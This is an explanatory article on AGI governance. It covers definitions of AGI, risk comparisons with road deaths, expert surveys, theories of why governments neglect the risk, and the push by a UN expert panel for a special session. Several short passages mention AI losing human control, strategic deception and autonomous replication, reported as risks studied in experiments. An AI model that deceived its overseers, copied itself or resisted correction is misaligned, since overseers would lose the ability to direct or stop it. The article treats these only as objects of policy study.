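# Calls for urgent attention to AGI governance, and why governments have been slow to respond

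## What it means to say AGI governance is neglected

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. AGI governance means the laws, treaties, institutions and standards that would control how companies and governments build, test, release and use such systems. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, former UN officials and some heads of AI companies have argued that governments neglect this subject, giving it less attention than its risks warrant. This claim is hard to test because, although anyone can roughly measure how much attention governments give the subject, how much it warrants depends on the probability of harm, which nobody knows how to establish.

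### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI does one kind of job. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are superhuman at their own tasks but can't do others. AGI would be able to do a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence, in the usual sense, would be far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Today's chatbots and software agents fall somewhere between narrow AI and AGI, and how close they are to AGI depends on the definition used.

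In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define AGI as a system that performs like the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would have to outperform, in virtually every domain, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead require AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which they test through ten equally weighted abilities taken from research on human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now well behind the frontier.

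A third definition is based on paid work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they do, expected it in 2050. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before that autumn's AI advances in mathematics.

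A system could pass the first of these tests years before it passed the last. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats the definition of AGI as a lasting dispute that better evidence about what AI can do will not settle. This creates a practical problem for lawmakers, because a rule that applies "to AGI" has no clear trigger until it specifies a threshold.

Rules for current AI products mostly address harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud, and they assume a seller or user whom a court can hold responsible. AGI governance would add rules for what the system does on its own. *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority* argues that past technologies were dangerous mainly because people misused them, whereas an AGI could also act against people's wishes. Jerome Glenn, who wrote the paper, heads The Millennium Project, a think tank, and chaired the expert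 panel that took the claim of neglect to the UN. He wants national licenses for AGI, a global observatory to give early warning, international certification that a system is controllable and does not deceive, and a UN convention with "red lines" that no developer may cross. He says the UN's existing texts on AI, including two General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact, cover current AI but not AGI.

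Much of AGI governance would have to apply before release, since nobody can withdraw a system that has escaped control. It would also have to cross borders. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for coordination among all the relevant companies and governments, because a race stops only if every participant stops. AGI governance does overlap with ordinary AI regulation, though. As Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI already lists loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, among four systemic risks that developers must assess.

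### Counting attention

Policy attention is the time, money, staff and formal decisions that governments give an issue. Five indicators between them cover most of it, along with the public pressure behind it and the rules that may come of it:

- Official mentions: how often laws, resolutions, speeches and debates name AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. Mentions are easy to search for and cost almost nothing to make, so they tend to flatter a government.
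- Budgets and staff. These are harder to fake, but a budget line marked "AI" may pay mostly for adopting the technology.
- Formal meetings: hearings, summits and committee sessions with the subject on the agenda, and the rank of the people who attend.
- Public salience, meaning how high people rank the issue against others, for instance when they name the country's most important problem unprompted. Strictly this measures the pressure on a government and not what the government does.
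- Binding rules: laws or treaty obligations with consequences for those who break them.

The same law can score well on some measures of government attention to AGI and poorly on others. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual U.S. defense act, ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee, chaired by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must meet at least once every three months, study how the United States or its adversaries might reach AGI, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The section scores well on mentions, meetings and the rank of the people involved. But it sets aside no money, does not define AGI, puts no duty on any company that trains AI models, and expires at the end of 2027. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, writing for the Institute for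 Law & AI, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the same act, many of them meant to speed up adoption, so a tally of AI provisions would badly overstate Congress's attention to AGI.

### What a risk warrants

ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, has a rule for the other side of the comparison. As Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, it advises organizations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, and then to allocate effort in proportion to the expected harm. In symbols:

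Expected loss = probability × harm

Expected harm alone is a poor guide to effort, however, because some large risks barely respond to anything a government can do. A second quantity corrects for that:

Value of acting = (expected loss × share of it that action removes) − cost of acting

Road deaths are a convenient yardstick because they are numerous, they change slowly from year to year, and every government already has a policy on them. Crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). This figure replaces the 1.19 million a year in WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), a fact sheet from two months earlier. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world population at 8.2 billion.

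At the 2025 rate, road crashes will kill 11.6 million people in ten years. Human extinction would kill 8.2 billion. AI therefore has the larger expected death toll if its chance of causing extinction within ten years is higher than 0.14%, or about 1 in 700 (11.6 million divided by 8.2 billion).

The answer depends on the assumptions. The third row of the table uses an alternative figure of 1.34 million road deaths in 2023, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, as reported in Health Policy Watch's *World commits to cut traffic deaths*. The last row adds an arbitrary 100 billion future people who would never be born.

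| Assumption | Break-even chance per decade |
|---|---|
| Everyone alive dies; 1.16 million road deaths a year | 0.14% |
| Everyone alive dies; 1.19 million road deaths a year | 0.145% |
| Everyone alive dies; 1.34 million road deaths a year | 0.16% |
| Everyone alive dies; governments halve the 2025 road toll | 0.07% |
| The catastrophe kills one person in ten | 1.4% |
| Everyone alive dies, and 100 billion future lives also count | 0.01% |

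The threshold depends mainly on how bad the catastrophe is and whose lives count. Together, those two choices change it by a factor of more than a hundred, while better road statistics would hardly change it. The calculation also takes current road safety as given, so it doesn't show whether governments do enough to prevent crashes. WHO's figures, which include a 17% rise in road deaths in its African region, suggest that some do not.

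The ranking can reverse when we compare the lives that action would save instead of the lives at risk. If the chance of extinction from AI is 1% per decade, the expected loss is 82 million lives, seven times the road toll. If good governance removed a tenth of that risk, it would save 8.2 million lives in expectation, more than the 5.8 million that halving road deaths would save over the same ten years. If it removed only a hundredth, it would save 820,000, far fewer than the road program. Any harm the governance causes also has to be subtracted. If it delayed new medicines that would have saved 3 million people, the 8.2 million would shrink to 5.2 million, again below the figure for roads (before subtracting any losses from the road program). So a person can accept a fairly high estimate of the danger and still doubt that AGI governance deserves more effort, if they think the available measures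 would do little.

### What experts estimate

Published estimates of AI risk answer different questions, and few can be compared directly with the road figures. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The question set no time limit, and disempowerment might not kill anyone, so the 5% is not an estimate of the chance of extinction per decade. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their answers were much closer together, with a median of about 10%, but they should not be treated as a second opinion because Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating their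 training data, which includes published polls of experts.

The most usable recent estimates of catastrophic risk from AI come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The institute asked for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert estimate was 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%.

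Spread evenly over the years to 2050, that comes to roughly 0.4% per decade if AI progress is slow and 2% if it is rapid. A catastrophe that kills one person in ten has the same expected death toll as roads when its probability is 1.4% per decade. By the median expert's estimates, AI's expected death toll is therefore below that of roads if progress is slow and above it if progress is rapid. The estimates are for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, so the expected toll is somewhat higher in both cases. The same experts attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid case, and about 30% in the slow one.

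In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons in between. The 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and road crashes kill more than a million people every year. The study is more useful for estimating how much action would help, which most surveys leave out. When the experts assumed that governments and companies adopt pragmatic safeguards, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five, though all 24 stayed above 5%.

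Prominent individuals often give higher estimates. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, as putting the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These figures show that some well-placed people are very worried, but people who volunteer estimates in public are not a representative sample of any group.

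### The objection that the numbers are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think governments should ignore all such figures. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that estimates of the risk of extinction through AI are only hunches, because forecasters have no comparable past cases and no theory from which to calculate the odds. By contrast, an insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the odds of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small ones and some physics.

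The hunches differ widely. In a 2022 tournament that the essay calls the best exercise of its kind, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI causes extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, gave 0.38%. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Spread over the decades to 2100, the experts' median is about 0.4% per decade and the superforecasters' about 0.05%. The road-death threshold of 0.14% lies between them, so AI has a larger expected death toll than road accidents under the experts' estimate but not under the superforecasters'.

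Past performance cannot settle which group that should be. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and a second who is identical except for never going below 1%. To be 95% sure of telling them apart by their scores, a judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. This is a serious problem for the calculation above because 1% is seven times the road threshold. A habit of never answering below 1% would be enough to rank AI above road deaths, and nobody could detect the habit from the scores. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that rephrasing what AI would have to be able to do shifted experts' median date for it by more than 69 years.

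Laboratory evidence has not filled the gap. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experiments on behavior that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged the risk "weakly plausible." They say this phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The experiments covered systems available up to mid-2025, so they are old by the field's standards.

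One reply is that nobody can avoid assuming a probability. A government might have to choose between a road program that would save a million lives over ten years and an equally expensive AI measure that would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. The AI measure saves more lives in expectation if the risk exceeds 0.12% per decade. A government that cares only about lives saved and picks the roads has acted as if the risk were lower, even if no official wrote a number down. Aryeh Englander made a related point in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the site's earlier name. He argued that if the forecasts are unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that explicit probabilities let others check who has been right about AI progress.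 Her argument supports forecasts of AI's abilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor also accept, better than it supports forecasts of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who would restrict people's freedom because of a guess. They also think that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, which would make the share of risk removed in the formula negative. The reply that inaction implies a probability seems right, but it doesn't make any particular estimate trustworthy. The claim of neglect is therefore strongest where it holds under both low and high estimates, for example as an argument for inexpensive measures such as monitoring, incident reporting and independent testing. It is weakest as an argument for halting development, where the downsides are large and much more depends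 on the risk estimate. Uuk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, advising regulators to keep investing in the capacity to evaluate AI systems without taking resources from risks that have better evidence behind them.

### Concern, salience, attention and binding action

People who agree on the size of the risk could still disagree about whether it is neglected, because they are looking at different responses to it. Concern is the share of people who say an issue worries them. It can be high while salience, or how highly people rank the issue against others, is low. In autumn 2026, for example, American voters worried about AI but ranked other problems above it. Official attention can grow without either, since the Pentagon can have a committee on AGI without public demand for one. Attention also need not lead to a binding rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's May and June survey,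 the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Governments can also take binding action through indirect routes. On June 12, 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two Anthropic models that were already released. In August, the EU's powers under Article 93 of its AI Act took effect. Some of the forecasters had named these powers as the most likely early route to blocking a release. The Pentagon committee, created specifically to think about AGI, has until the end of January 2027 to report, and its recommendations will bind AI companies only if Congress or a regulator acts on them.

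## Why a large risk can receive little attention

Governments spend heavily on some unlikely dangers and almost nothing on others, and the size of the danger accounts for only part of the difference. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have offered at least six explanations. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about AGI governance.

### How often UN documents mention existential risk

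Boyd and Wilson (2020) tried to measure this neglect in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*. They searched the UN Digital Library for mentions of existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Of the 97 mentions they found, 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. That left 30 for all other threats, such as AI, engineered organisms and supervolcanoes, and for existential risk in general. Boyd and Wilson consider this inadequate and want UN members to treat the other threats more like they already treat nuclear war and asteroids.

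The total of 97 is hard to interpret. It depends on the search terms, since delegates can debate AI without calling it an existential risk. It is also given without a comparison, such as the number of UN documents on malaria or road safety, and it predates the General Assembly's resolutions on AI. The dominance of nuclear war is more informative. Nuclear weapons have killed people within living memory, and they have been on the UN's agenda since the General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946.

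The UN has since shown some interest in the wider category. A review for the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council (ISC) followed a 2023 briefing note on hazards with catastrophic or existential potential. Researchers have been far more active. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found 3,437 research documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. The field has grown considerably over two decades, so a lack of interested specialists can't be the main reason for governments' silence.

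### Memorable examples and a poor sense of scale

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, traces several mistakes to it. People overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, and in a 1979 study their errors correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with selective reporting in two newspapers. People who live on flood plains often refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidized prices, and they tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst they need to worry about. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so people who judge risks this way have no example that would make one seem likely.

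The number of victims has little effect on how much people care. Researchers asked three groups how large a tax increase they would accept to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People respond somewhat more to the number of human deaths. When another study raised the stated death rate from chlorinated water 600-fold, the amount people offered to pay rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. Hypothetical payments are a weak guide to real ones, but only a very large error could explain the gap between a fourfold and a 600-fold increase.

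Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, builds a theory of politics on these findings. In the tragedy of the commons, people overuse a shared resource, but they can see the damage and learn to cooperate. A society can't learn from a catastrophe so rare that the first one may be the last. Wiener thinks this is a better argument for precaution than uncertainty is. Vivid dangers usually frighten the public more than experts, but Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about these rare catastrophes.

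Recent surveys complicate this account, because the public does not seem to think extinction especially unlikely. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) ran five studies in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese respondent at 15%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A separate survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk gave a median estimate of 6%. In one sample, more than nine in ten Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk.

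When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about extinction alone, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when a second sample ranked eight issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Car crashes came last. The median American said the chance of extinction this century would have to reach 30% before it deserved first place. The philosopher Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues instead that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and complains that people forget this in public debate about AI.

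Explaining the stakes did little to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to deserve top priority. This lowered their median threshold for human extinction to 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. But when both groups divided limited resources between preventing extinction and addressing current problems, their average scores of 0.64 and 0.54 did not differ significantly, on a scale from −3 to +3 where positive scores favor preventing extinction. A lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on multiplying probability by harm didn't change priorities either. The positive averages show that extinction's low rank depends partly on how researchers ask the question. Moral views may also be part of the explanation. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber,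 2019) found among 2,507 British and American participants that people want to prevent extinction but do not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. That would make the loss of billions of future lives an unpersuasive argument for giving the issue higher priority.

If psychology is the main obstacle, better estimates of AI risk will do little to advance AGI governance, and attention will follow incidents that people can picture. But a series of contained AI failures might lead people to believe that AI failures are small, just as minor floods seem to make them think floods are.

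### Voters who reward relief and ignore prevention

The best evidence on electoral incentives comes from how voters respond to spending on storms, floods and fires. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined county results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. It compared each county with itself over time, after allowing for national swings. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in that county, or about one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

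Healy and Malhotra compared disaster damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. An extra 1% of spending was associated with 0.105% less damage. Spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so 1% is $6.7 million. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 0.105% is about $49 million. That works out to $7.37 saved per dollar within a single cycle, or about $15 when later savings are included, assuming 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear on the projects.

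These figures are imprecise. The standard error on the 0.105% implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle saving. The figures are also averages, and if governments fund the most urgent projects first, each additional dollar will save less than the one before. Even at the low end of the range, preparedness saves more than it costs, yet voters gave no credit for it.

Impatience does not fully explain the pattern. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when a president started and finished them within one term, and relief in the year before an election won no more votes than relief spread over three years. Voters rewarded money paid directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as grants for clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra note that governments did spend heavily on one kind of prevention, airport security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they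 think they did so because it was visible.

Testing AI systems before release benefits the public as a whole, but when it works, it prevents harm that the public never sees. Elected leaders are therefore likely to underfund it and to prefer aid to identifiable victims, such as workers who lose their jobs, or conspicuous action after an accident. This can't explain neglect by governments that don't face competitive elections.

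### Safety as a global public good

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. If one country slows its AI development and so lowers the risk of a worldwide disaster, every country benefits, but only that country bears the burden of slowing down. Suppose that five countries have leading AI developers, and that each country that slows down gives up 10 units but lowers every country's expected losses by 3. If all five slow down, each gains 15 and gives up 10, for a net gain of 5. If four slow down, the fifth gains 12 and gives up nothing. If only one slows down, it has a net loss of 7. Each country does better by not slowing down, whatever the others do, so none slows down and all miss the net gain of 5.

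Competition for military or economic advantage makes this worse, because holding back is a greater disadvantage when a rival is pressing ahead. Existential risks are also typically "transnational and intergenerational," according to Future of Humanity Institute (2017), a report from the former Oxford research center, and future generations cannot pay or bargain for restraint.

If each country's restraint lowered everyone's losses by 12 instead of 3, each would hold back out of self-interest. If restraint worked only when every country joined in, each would want to hold back if it could be sure the others would too, so the main task would be verification. AI could resemble any of these games, depending on what leaders believe about loss of control. A government that thinks a runaway system would destroy its maker along with everyone else expects to gain much less from winning a race.

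The same incentives can make expert warnings useless. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models an expert who cares about everyone's welfare and advises parties who each contribute to a common harm. The parties can't verify the advice, and they know the expert has a reason to exaggerate, because each of them would choose to cut back less than is best for the group. Under mild assumptions, they ignore the expert entirely when there are many parties or when the damage is not severe. This result is mathematical and not based on data. Taken at face value, it is mildly encouraging for AI, because a few companies and countries lead and the feared damage is extreme. Warnings about AI might therefore be heeded where warnings about a harm with thousands of contributors would be ignored.

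Countries without frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have the least to lose from strict rules, so they are likely to adopt or demand them first. Countries that host these companies will probably prefer voluntary pledges, and accept binding limits only if their rivals do too and compliance can be checked.

### Concentrated interests against diffuse ones

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. For example, a safety rule might cost five AI companies $1 billion each and be worth $50 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $15 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion. But each company would have a strong incentive to hire lobbyists to fight the rule, while a citizen would gain at most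 $50 by supporting it and would benefit anyway if others did the work. Olson's main evidence came from American labor unions and farm organizations. He argued that the large ones held together because they could compel people to join or reserve some benefits for members, and that a shared interest alone would not have been enough.

AI risk fits this description. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, which summarizes Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts, reports that respondents considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks. They assigned the main responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Developers would bear the direct cost of most AGI rules, and some lobby heavily.

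Diffuse interests sometimes win, as the environmental laws of many countries show. *Publicity, Pressure, and Environmental Legislation* (Wilson and Fuchs, 2009) studies "availability campaigns," which use publicity about memorable cases to pressure legislators. These campaigns help the unorganized public because people tend to judge risk by examples. Diffuse interests can also ally with a concentrated one, and unions, insurers and publishers all have their own reasons to want limits on AI companies.

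If Olson is right, AI bills will lose their most expensive provisions at stages the public doesn't follow, and the rules that survive will burden the leading companies least. The heads of some AI companies have nevertheless asked for regulation. They may be sincere, or they may expect rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Their public statements are consistent with both explanations, so their companies' actions on particular bills are better evidence.

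### No agreed problem to act on

Experts define both AGI and existential risk in several ways, which makes it hard for officials to write rules against either. The existential risk researchers Cremer and Kemp argue that their field's dominant school defines the term as the loss of very large amounts of value, and that this definition rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people don't share. If they are right, a diplomat who uses the term may seem to endorse those assumptions, which is a good reason to leave it out of a resolution.

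Disagreement about the size of the risk also delays action. Ministers can justify waiting by citing the superforecasters' low estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, or justify acting by citing the AI experts' higher ones. Companies that oppose a rule can cite the low estimates too, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from the disagreement itself and how much from people who use it to argue against acting.

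There is less direct evidence for this explanation than for the electoral one. Governments act on disputed problems, and vagueness can help at first because people with different worries can support the same inquiry. Congress created the Pentagon's committee on AGI without defining AGI. Disputed definitions therefore probably hinder binding rules more than they hinder attention. The likely result is many panels and reports, while the rules that do pass will probably avoid the word "AGI" and apply to things an inspector can measure, such as the computing power used in training.

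### Scarce attention that moves in bursts

A legislature can take up only a few subjects at a time, so an issue may wait for years even if nobody opposes action on it. "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes an "issue-attention cycle" in public concern. For some time, only specialists care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which is at first enthusiastic about solving it. People gradually realize what a solution would cost, lose interest, and turn to another issue. The agencies and programs that governments created during the period of enthusiasm usually remain.

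John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is about how an issue gets its turn. Kingdon interviewed people in and around the US federal government 247 times between 1976 and 1979, mostly about health and transportation, and concluded that three largely independent streams have to come together:

- Problems: a crisis, a statistic or a complaint persuades officials that a situation needs fixing.
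- Policies: specialists have a workable proposal ready, often after years of refining it.
- Politics: the public mood, an election result or a change of officials makes action attractive.

When all three line up, a "policy window" opens, usually for a short time. Advocates whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs try to attach their proposal to the problem before the window closes. An alarming event changes little if nobody has drafted a solution, and a good proposal can go unused for a decade before a window opens.

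*The Politics of Attention* (2005), by Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, examines yearly changes in categories of US federal spending since the Second World War. There were more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones and more huge jumps than in a bell curve, which the changes would roughly follow if governments adjusted smoothly to new information. Jones and Baumgartner attribute this to friction in institutions, which ignore warnings until the pressure exceeds some threshold and then overcorrect. On this view, both long neglect of a risk and a sudden rush to deal with it are weak evidence of its size. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) argues that public concern can also snowball whether or not a danger is large, because people take it more seriously when others talk about it and then talk about it themselves.

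The response to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, fits most of this pattern. Experts had called the flood defenses of California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" that January, as Healy and Malhotra recount, but large-scale action came only after the hurricane, some 2,000 miles away. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. Interest then seems to have faded in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding, and by mid-2008 only 2% of voters named flood protection as their top concern. The actual fall is probably smaller, since the later figure counts only first choices.

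However, a single famous case can mislead. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) tested whether disasters lead to reform, using data from 85 countries. They measured how often disasters struck each country from 2007 to 2011, and how many people died or suffered losses, relative to the country's own history. They compared this with how much its policies for reducing disaster risk improved over the next four years. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative. Governments scored their own progress on a five-point scale, so the data may miss real reforms and include some that never happened. Still, if disasters reliably led to reform, the data should show some sign of it.

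These theories imply that AGI governance will receive little attention for long periods, then sudden surges of attention out of proportion to any new evidence, and that the resulting laws will consist mostly of existing proposals.

### Where the explanations conflict

An AI incident that alarms specialists and makes the news but kills nobody could still lead to a law, on Kingdon's account, if a bill is ready and the political mood is favorable. The event only has to open a policy window. Electoral incentives make a law less likely, since there are no victims to compensate and voters give little credit for preventing the next incident. On Olson's argument, the response depends on who was harmed, and large companies would have the means and the motive to demand protection. Psychologically, the incident could increase concern by supplying a memorable example, or reduce it by suggesting that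 AI accidents are survivable. Nohrstedt and colleagues found that even unusually deadly disasters in their data did not lead to better policy, which is a reason to doubt that deaths are the deciding factor.

The explanations also disagree about whether informing people would help. The experiments by Coleman and colleagues suggest that explaining the stakes will barely change the public's priorities. If the obstacle is that officials have no clear problem to act on, patient briefings and expert consensus should work on legislators even while voters remain uninterested. Kingdon would expect briefings to achieve little for years and then a great deal within a few months, so an observer who stopped watching too early would wrongly conclude that they had failed.

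The effects of global competition and industry lobbying are harder to tell apart, because either would lead to weak rules in the United States. The clearest test would be a verifiable agreement with China to limit the most dangerous systems. If fear of losing a race is holding American legislators back, domestic rules should follow soon after the agreement. If lobbying is the obstacle, the rules should remain stalled, and companies should start objecting to the cost of regulation instead of citing China.

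The theories of attention also imply different outcomes for the surge in the second half of 2026. Downs would expect interest to fade as the burden of serious rules becomes clear, leaving a few offices and reporting duties. Jones and Baumgartner would allow for a much larger and more lasting change if the pressure built up over years of neglect has now passed the threshold. As of December 2026 it is too early to tell which is right, because the decline Downs describes begins only when somebody has to bear the burden of the rules.

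## The expert panel that asked the UN for a special session on AGI

Since 2024, Jerome Glenn and his allies have tried to persuade the UN General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. They fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs, because they had a proposal ready and needed a way to get it onto the agenda. A council of former Assembly presidents took up the idea and convened an expert panel chaired by Glenn, which called for the session in May 2025. By early December 2026 the Assembly had not held one, although it had created two new bodies for AI in general.

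### How the panel came about

Before the panel existed, The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024) called for a special session on AGI. Its 230 signatories from politics, business and academia also wanted a volunteer committee to write a UN treaty on AI, as a possible step toward a new agency.

Seven weeks later, Glenn spoke in Seoul to the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly (UNCPGA). Every former president of the Assembly belongs to this council, which dates from 1992. It had resumed meeting only in October 2022, according to The Peninsula's *UNCPGA expresses concern over increasing global conflicts* (2024). The council can advise and lobby, but it can't pass resolutions or speak for the UN's member states.

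The council's Seoul declaration called for a panel of AGI experts. According to *Mini Trip Report Korea* (Glenn, 2024), the experts would write a statement for the Assembly's president that would lead to a special session, and the council asked Glenn to help shape it. The panel's terms of reference are included in *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (UNCPGA, 2025), the Dutch translation of its report. They assert that AGI gets too little attention, tell the panel to stress the urgency of the issue, and name a special session as probably the fastest way to start a global conversation. Because the council had more or less asked the panel to recommend a special session, the recommendation is weak evidence that the UN needs one.

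The nine members were nevertheless well qualified to describe the technology and the politics around it. Besides Glenn, they were:

- Yoshua Bengio, who also chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for some 30 governments
- Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook
- Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance
- Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea's AI safety institute
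- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk
- José Jaime Villalobos, a Costa Rican lawyer at the same institute
- Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy
- Mariana Todorova, a former member of Bulgaria's parliament

All nine thought that AGI could well arrive within the decade, so nobody on the panel was there to argue the opposite.

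The panel met online from January 2025, took a first version to the council's meeting in Bratislava in April, and released the final report on May 28. By then the panel had formally submitted the report to the Assembly's president, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). Some press coverage overstated the report's authority. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* presented it as a warning from the UN itself.

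### The argument for starting now

The report's case is mainly about timing:

1. Companies or governments may build AGI before 2030.
2. International agreements take years to negotiate and put into effect.
3. Existing UN texts deal with current AI and not with AGI.
4. Some of the harm that AGI could do is irreversible.
5. Governments should therefore start work now, before anyone knows when AGI will arrive.

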